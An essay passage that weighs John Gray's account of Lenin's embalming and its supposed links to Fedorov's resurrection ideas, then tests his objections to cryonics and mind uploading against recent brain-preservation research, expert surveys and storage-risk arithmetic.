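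Krasin's private papers from early 1924 could show what he intended, especially any letter or memorandum in which he argued for buying the German equipment. If he wrote that the cold had to protect Lenin's tissues for future science, Gray would be right about him. In Kuchinov's interview *Anya Bernstein*, Bernstein says it is uncertain whether Krasin was a direct follower of Fedorov. She is "agnostic" about whether anyone preserved Lenin for resurrection, and says that historians have yet to examine the relevant archives.

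### What the commission decided

Krasin did not control the decision. The Wilson Quarterly says he established the commission, but a note to the French translation of his article lists its eight original members, and he is not among them. Krasin himself wrote in February that the commission would "probably" organise the architectural competitions, which suggests that he wasn't running it. He did take part in its discussions about how to preserve the body, where his engineering training was useful.

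Tarasov explains the preservation as a series of improvised decisions. Dzerzhinsky and others first argued that letting people say goodbye was politically necessary, and the crowds and cold weather then gave them more time. Party leaders only later began to think of the tomb as a place of pilgrimage for communists from around the world. Scientific American's *Lenin's Body Improves with Age*, which draws on Yurchak's research, reports that most Soviet leaders at first opposed keeping the body beyond a temporary display.

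Tarasov may make the process sound a little too accidental. Two days after Lenin's death, Dzerzhinsky told the commission that "kings are embalmed because they are kings", and that the real question was how to preserve Lenin. Stalin is also said to have proposed embalming at a secret meeting in October 1923, while Lenin was still alive, and Trotsky, Bukharin and Kamenev to have objected. Nobody took minutes, so the story is hard to check. In the version The Stalin Era takes from Tumarkin, Stalin wanted to keep the body long enough for people to get used to the idea "that Lenin is no longer among us". If he did say that, he planned the embalming earlier than Tarasov's account allows, and he expected Lenin's death to be permanent.

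The most useful evidence is a discussion among Soviet officials that Yurchak has published and The Stalin Era quotes. Vyacheslav Molotov opposed both freezing the body and putting it in liquid, but had no other idea. A doctor suggested a transparent capsule filled with nitrogen. Krasin objected that some bacteria can live without oxygen. Avel Enukidze concluded that they should freeze Lenin "without promising to anyone that this is done for posterity", and that they would have to close the body up if it kept changing. Kliment Voroshilov proposed doing nothing, and thought another year without change would be "already good enough".

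This helps to explain how the Central Committee could vote for freezing while the commission still expected a burial. It also counts strongly against Gray. Officials, including Krasin, were discussing in private whether to freeze Lenin, and in the quoted exchange nobody gives revival as a reason. A group that hoped to revive Lenin would hardly have been satisfied with one more year. It would also have had little reason to reject specimen fluid because of its appearance, which matters to visitors but has little to do with whether future scientists could use the tissue.

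Gray finds support for his reading in the new name the commission took in late March. Its Russian name now included the phrase *uvekovechenie pamyati*, the perpetuation of Lenin's memory. The first word comes from the Russian for an age or a century, and the phrase is a normal one for putting up monuments and naming streets after people. Tarasov's "Perpetuating the Memory of Lenin" keeps that meaning. The Kennan Institute uses "Immortalization of Lenin's Memory", which is grander but still refers to the memory. Gray's "Immortalization Commission" leaves out the memory, so an English reader could easily think the commission's job was to make Lenin immortal, which the Russian name does not imply. The commission changed its name at about the time of the decision to embalm, but the change would have made sense anyway, as the funeral was over and the commission now had a memorial to look after.

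The architect Alexei Shchusev's remark about the cube is also weak evidence. At a commission meeting in January 1924 he said that Lenin was eternal, that "in architecture the cube is eternal", and that the mausoleum should derive from a cube. Gray connects this with the painter Kazimir Malevich, who believed that the cube stood for a fourth dimension without death. Shchusev may have believed something similar, but he can't have meant that the corpse was eternal. He was designing a temporary building, and The Charnel-House's *Burying Lenin* (2013) notes that the authorities at first intended to display the body for only a few weeks.

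The removal of Lenin's brain at the autopsy shows that nobody was planning a revival on the day after his death, but it is weaker evidence of what Krasin hoped for later. Scientists studied the brain for signs of genius, and a Moscow institute still keeps pieces of it. The Wilson Quarterly says that decay and the study of the brain "soon foreclosed" resurrection, but Abrikosov had removed the brain before anyone tried to cool the tomb. If Krasin hoped to revive Lenin, he must have known that the body had no brain. To a modern reader, a body revived without its brain would not be Lenin, but that might not have bothered someone who expected science to become all-powerful.

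The commission's full minutes from January to March 1924 and the papers behind the decision of 25 March could settle what it intended. To support Gray's view, these records would need to include a member arguing for preservation because Lenin might live again, and some sign that the others took the argument seriously.

### Saints' relics and the body in the laboratory

Even if nobody planned to revive Lenin, Fedorov and the God-builders may have made preserving his body seem natural. Tumarkin's argument in *Lenin Lives!* (1983), her history of the Lenin cult, is closer to this. She includes them among several influences, along with popular grief, the party's need for a unifying symbol, and the Orthodox custom of honouring the bodies of saints. She thinks that God-building and the later treatment of Lenin both "sought a true deification of man". This is plausible because Lunacharsky, a God-builder,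 helped to plan the mausoleum, though his own doctrine had ruled out worshipping individuals.

In *Form versus Matter*, Yurchak calls talk of a plan to resurrect Lenin "pure speculation" and says that Russian media have repeated the claim about Fedorov without substantiating it. He also criticises the comparison with relics, and cites another critic of it, Benno Ennker, a German historian who wrote a 1997 book on the origins of the Lenin cult. Yurchak argues that a saint's body counts as incorruptible when its original matter survives, even if its form does not. When the Church opened the grave of Sergius of Radonezh in 1422, thirty years after his death, it found only bones and hair and declared them incorruptible. The Moscow laboratory instead preserves the form of Lenin's body, maintaining its shape, colour, weight and flexible joints while continually replacing the flesh with artificial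 materials.

This difference is real, but it doesn't fully answer Tumarkin. Visitors could not see what was under Lenin's skin, and a peasant used to honouring saints might have treated the body as a relic whatever it was made of. Bolsheviks noticed the resemblance too. Kamenev reportedly called the embalming idea priest-mongering, and Enukidze felt he had to deny that anyone wanted to make a "relic". Yurchak's better argument is that the government always stressed the work of its scientists. Tumarkin herself notes that the commission told the public the body had begun to decay, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted people to see the preservation as a miracle.

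The philosopher Boris Groys explains the display very differently. In a passage reproduced in The Charnel-House's *Lenin's tomb* (2014), he argues that the corpse was meant to prove that Lenin "really and irrevocably died", so that people could appeal to him only through the heirs who stood on top of his tomb. Groys is interpreting the mausoleum rather than reporting what anyone said in 1924, but he identifies a good reason for Lenin's successors not to want him back.

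Yurchak's findings about the laboratory are stronger evidence about later decades than about 1924. Yuri Lopukhin, a senior scientist there for many years, chuckled when Yurchak asked him about resurrection, and said that the body had changed too much to be revived. The staff had replaced fat under the skin with a mixture of paraffin, glycerine and carotene. During an inspection in November 1943, the Soviet health minister, Georgii Miterev, asked Zbarsky whether artificial material would eventually replace all the fat in the body. Zbarsky said that it would, and the inspectors were satisfied.

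## Do Gray's objections hold against cryonics and mind uploading?

Gray's history cannot show whether cryonics or mind uploading will work. His direct objections are more useful, especially the one about institutions, but research published in 2025 and 2026 has made the one about freezing outdated.

### What an idea's origins can show

The "tainted lineage" Tenner describes can't show that the technology will fail. Judging whether a belief is true by its origin is the genetic fallacy, and the Russians in Gray's own book show why it is a mistake. Tsiolkovsky's mysticism did not make his mathematics wrong. Bogdanov died from his blood exchanges, but hospitals now give transfusions every day. Knowing what these men hoped for wouldn't have helped anyone predict which of their ideas would work.

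A history of failed hopes can still show that people who badly want something are poor judges of how close it is. Krasin was certain that science would resurrect great men, and he was wrong about the timing, though not necessarily about the possibility. A long run of such mistakes is a good reason to discount the next confident forecast, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody will ever succeed, because many failed attempts can precede a successful invention.

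The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a similar comparison with alchemy in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), recalling that the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II squandered his realm's money on the search for the Philosopher's Stone. The money was wasted even though physicists did eventually learn to turn one element into another, by methods no alchemist could have imagined. BMJ's reviewer thought Gray's history showed only that "people sometimes do silly things". This is too dismissive, since a patron deciding what to fund would want to know how often people have done them.

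Some transhumanists welcome Fedorov as a forerunner. The Mormon Transhumanist Association includes him in its collection of non-Mormon writing on resurrection, and Comment's *Don't Die?* (2026) reports that the investor Peter Thiel has linked his own projects to Russian cosmism. Gray thinks transhumanists don't realise how much they owe to religion, but Mormon transhumanists know this and count it in the idea's favour. However, transhumanists who accept Fedorov also take on his task of resurrecting all the dead, and cryonics can do nothing for the billions of people whose bodies nobody preserved.

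### Freezing damages the body

Gray uses Lenin as his example of freezing damage. In 2017 he also asked whether the bodies that came out of cryonic storage would be the dead reborn or "clones of human beings who had died for ever". The neuroscientist Michael Hendricks was blunter in 2015, calling revival "an abjectly false hope" and saying that it was certainly impossible with the frozen tissue that cryonics companies offered (quoted in Fortune, 2018).

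They are right about ordinary freezing. Ice crystals tear tissue apart, and *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a review of recent work on brain preservation, describes large ice cavities in rabbit brains that researchers had treated with glycerol and frozen slowly. The alternative, vitrification, replaces much of the tissue's water with antifreeze chemicals so that the tissue sets like glass, without ice.

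The best evidence for vitrification comes from mice. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) cut slices about a third of a millimetre thick from the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. They cooled the slices to −196°C in liquid nitrogen and stored them for between ten minutes and seven days. After rewarming, the cells fired and passed signals to one another. Their connections could still undergo long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength that neuroscientists associate with learning. Signals rose to 138% of their starting level, against 158% in fresh slices. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only seven or eight slices. The treated tissue used about a quarter less oxygen than fresh tissue, and nearly all of that drop came from the chemicals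 rather than the cold.

The same researchers then vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull and kept them at −140°C for up to eight days. Only one attempt in three produced tissue they could test. They tested slices of it, and did not revive any mice or check whether memories had survived. A human brain is also about three thousand times as heavy as a mouse's, which makes it much harder to warm quickly enough to prevent ice from forming.

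The evidence from human tissue is thinner. Gregory Fahy and colleagues at the company 21st Century Medicine studied samples from the brain of a 73-year-old man who had died of cancer. He had been short of oxygen for two days before death, and three more hours passed before anyone began pumping in the antifreeze. The samples then spent four years in liquid nitrogen. The study's abstract, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, reports mostly intact cells and synapses (the junctions between neurons) and no ice damage. But the antifreeze draws out so much water that a brain can lose half its weight, and the shrinkage hides fine detail. As *Honey, I shrunk the brain* points out, the researchers examined the rehydrated human samples only under a light microscope, which can't show whether the wiring is intact.

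### Preserving the structure and giving up on the cells

The American company Nectome instead first pumps in aldehydes, chemicals that lock the brain's proteins in place, then adds antifreeze and cools the brain. This is closer to embalming than to Krasin's refrigerator. The procedure is "100% fatal", as the founders told Fortune, so anyone who wanted the person back would have to build a copy from the preserved structure or repair the brain almost molecule by molecule.

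The method preserves brain structure very well in animals. Nectome's own account, *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, describes a three-day session in which the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth watched the preservation of a rabbit and a pig and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he left them. He later scanned pieces from randomly chosen regions. He and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung agreed that the brains were traceable, meaning that someone could follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins.

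Those animals were under anaesthetic when the procedure began, but the law requires Nectome to wait until a human client is dead. Experiments on rats suggested that the company has about twelve minutes after the heart stops. In a 2026 study, its team finished the surgery on a pig in four and a half minutes, and the brain looked traceable. Future Timeline (2026) notes that the study showed no recovery of brain activity or memory. The company also tried the method on a 46-year-old man who had died of the nerve disease ALS and had donated his body. It reached him 90 minutes after death, and Hayworth did not think the brain was traceable.

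Nectome therefore plans to work with terminally ill people who choose a medically assisted death, according to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026). This is bad news for most of the people already preserved, who number several hundred according to epocrates' *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026), because Nectome says that emergency cryonics teams typically take much longer than 90 minutes. A brain that nobody can trace today might still contain enough information for some later method, but there is no good evidence that it does. Song and Dever, who support preservation, admit in *Brain Freeze* that doing it perfectly has turned out to be "much, much harder" than the founders of cryonics expected. So Gray's objection is out of date about what a laboratory can do with an animal, but it is probably still right about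 most of the people in storage.

### Does the structure hold the memories?

All this assumes that memories are stored in the brain's structure, and neuroscientists disagree about how far that is true. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them in the autumn of 2024 for *What are memories made of?* About 70% agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. The respondents' median estimate of the probability that anyone could ever decode at least some memories from a brain preserved by the aldehyde method was 41%, but their answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

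The survey has weaknesses. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists replied, and two of the three authors work at organisations with an interest in brain preservation. Respondents also had to assume that the preservation had gone perfectly. The specialists gave lower estimates than the rest, at 30% against 50%, but only 33 of them took part, so the difference could be chance. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with Hendricks's certainty. The typical expert gave the idea about a two in five chance and so did not regard it as absurd, though this doesn't show that it is true.

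### Would an upload be the person?

Gray has his own version of the worry that an upload would be only a copy. He told Big Think that uploading would capture only the conscious part of a person, while most of a person's creativity comes from parts they aren't aware of. He said the result would be a "thinned-out cartoon", and that he wouldn't accept that kind of immortality if offered it.

This is a good objection to some kinds of upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes as the original. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. Such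 a model is very close to Gray's cartoon. An emulation would copy the neurons, and the same neurons carry out the brain's conscious and unconscious processes, so Gray's argument doesn't apply to it.

But nobody has emulated a person or come close. Researchers have mapped every connection in the brains of several adult fruit flies, and models built from such maps reproduce some known activity. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once in enough detail to catch every signal. Working out what a neuron does from its structure alone is also an unsolved problem. It matters especially for people already in storage, because it is too late to record their brain activity. The neuroscientists in the 2024 survey put the chance that a preserved brain could in theory yield a working emulation at 40%, or 62% if someone had recorded its activity beforehand. Their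 median date for the first human emulation was 2125.

Even a perfect upload might be a new person who remembers being the old one. If a technician ran the same file on two computers, there would be two such people, and they couldn't both be the one who died. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* answers with what it calls patternism, the view that a person is a pattern, which can continue in another material. It adds that people have been "uploading" themselves ever since they invented language and writing. That comparison weakens the case for patternism, because writing novels that survive did not keep Tolstoy alive. Patternists have a better reply to the two-computer case. They can say that what people should care about is whether someone carries on with their memories, character and plans, and that having two such successors would be strange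 but not like dying.

Gray is badly placed to reject this reply. If a self is only a bundle of experiences, as he and Hume think, it is hard to say what a complete copy would lack. Someone who believes in souls could say what is missing, and so could someone who thinks a person is a particular living animal. The second view is closer to Gray's usual view of human beings, but to rely on it he would have to give up some of what he says about the self. Better brain imaging won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what a person is.

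### Uploaded minds still need machines

Gray argues that an uploaded mind would depend on matter as much as a living one does. Cyberspace is made of computers and networks, and if someone destroyed these, the minds in them would be "snuffed out". He contrasts transhumanists with the Roman poet Lucretius, a consistent materialist who held that the mind dies with the body. In his 2014 article, Gray added that uploaded minds would be targets in cyberwar.

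Supporters of uploading can accept most of this. Air & Space's *The Quest to Upload Your Mind Into the Digital Space* says that uploading, which Hayworth hopes to undergo, would make him effectively immortal "as long as someone keeps the power on". A materialist can also consistently hope to be uploaded, because even if the mind needs matter, as Lucretius thought, it doesn't follow that it needs neurons.

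The practical answer is to keep backups in many places, which no one can do with a living brain. But a backup only helps people who believe a copy of them would be them. Anyone who doesn't will think the person died when the first computer failed. The backups would also share any flaw in their software, so an attacker who found one might be able to destroy them all.

Gray does show that uploading could not make anyone invulnerable, which is a fair point against Kurzweil's promise of transcending death. But it isn't a reason to refuse a much longer life, and Gray more or less agrees. He told Big Think that he might well accept extra years of good health, adding that "indefinite longevity is not immortality".

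### A century in storage

In the 1980s Gray met cryonics enthusiasts in California and asked how long it would take to develop technology to revive frozen bodies. They said not much more than a century. He asked them to think about the upheavals of the previous hundred years or so. He said the storage companies would surely go bust, wars would cut off the power, and the laws protecting the bodies might disappear. Gray writes that they "looked at me blankly".

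They could have answered with some arithmetic. If storage has the same chance *p* of failing every year, the chance that a body is still safe after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. About 37% of bodies would survive a century if the annual chance of failure were 1%, and about 82% would if it were 0.2%. Gray is therefore wrong to treat failure as nearly certain, but even a small annual risk becomes serious over a century.

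The wait could also be longer. The neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation was 2125, about a century away, but the median year by which they were 90% confident of one was 2200. Over the 174 years until then, the two survival rates fall to about 17% and 71%.

Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. A 0.2% annual risk means one failure every 500 years on average, and a handful of organisations working for about six decades can't provide enough experience to distinguish that from 1%. The early record was bad. In the 1970s, bodies in a cemetery vault in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, thawed after the Cryonics Society of California ran short of money for cooling. James Bedford, a psychology professor who died in 1967, is still in storage after 59 years. He left $100,000 to pay for his preservation, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Humanity’s undying quest for immortality*. His case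 alone is weak evidence for the lower rate, because a body would have a 55% chance of lasting that long at the higher rate and 89% at the lower one. He is also famous because he is the early patient who lasted.

The formula also assumes a constant risk, which is probably wrong, since organisations may learn from early failures, while patients may lose protection as the relatives who remember them die. Failures also come in groups. If a company holding a hundred bodies collapses, all hundred may thaw unless another organisation takes them over. The 37% is therefore an average over many possible futures, and the actual share could be close to all or none. A body that survives in its tank still needs someone in the future who is able and willing to revive it.

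Power cuts are less of a threat than Gray supposed, because a liquid nitrogen tank works like a large vacuum flask and needs regular refilling rather than electricity. Brains preserved by Nectome's method may be less vulnerable still. The company preserved a rat's brain, cut it in half, and kept one half at −32°C and the other in an oven at 60°C for twelve hours, which it estimates is equivalent to at least a week at room temperature. An outside observer, Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, chose slices at random from each half and judged the two almost equally well preserved. A brain preserved this way would survive a blackout or a late delivery, but not the collapse of the organisation storing it.

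Lenin's body outlasted the Soviet state, but governments paid for its upkeep and crowds came to see it, while a cryonics patient has neither form of support. The arithmetic supports Gray's objection more than it supports the cryonicists' confidence, because they had apparently never considered the risk.

### Who could afford it

Gray's worry that the rich would get most of the benefit is about fairness and has no bearing on whether the technology works. The prices for preservation alone are high but not absurd. Nectome has sold places in advance for $100,000, with a $20,000 option for people willing to wait ten years before using it. Many middle-class Americans could afford the lower price, though most people in the world could not.

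Uploading a mind would require mapping a brain, which is still very expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first complete map of a worm's nervous system to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at that price a single map would cost more than $8 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish's. For a map to cost $1 million, the cost per neuron would have to fall by a factor of more than eight million. If it fell that far, there would be no obvious reason for it to stop at a price only millionaires could pay, though the computers running the emulation would cost money for as long as the person existed.

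For now, how people die may exclude more of them than the price does. Nectome's twelve-minute limit means a client has to die at an arranged time, in a place where assisted death is legal, with a surgical team waiting. Even people who could afford the procedure could not be preserved well if they died in a car crash, or of dementia in a country that forbids assisted death.
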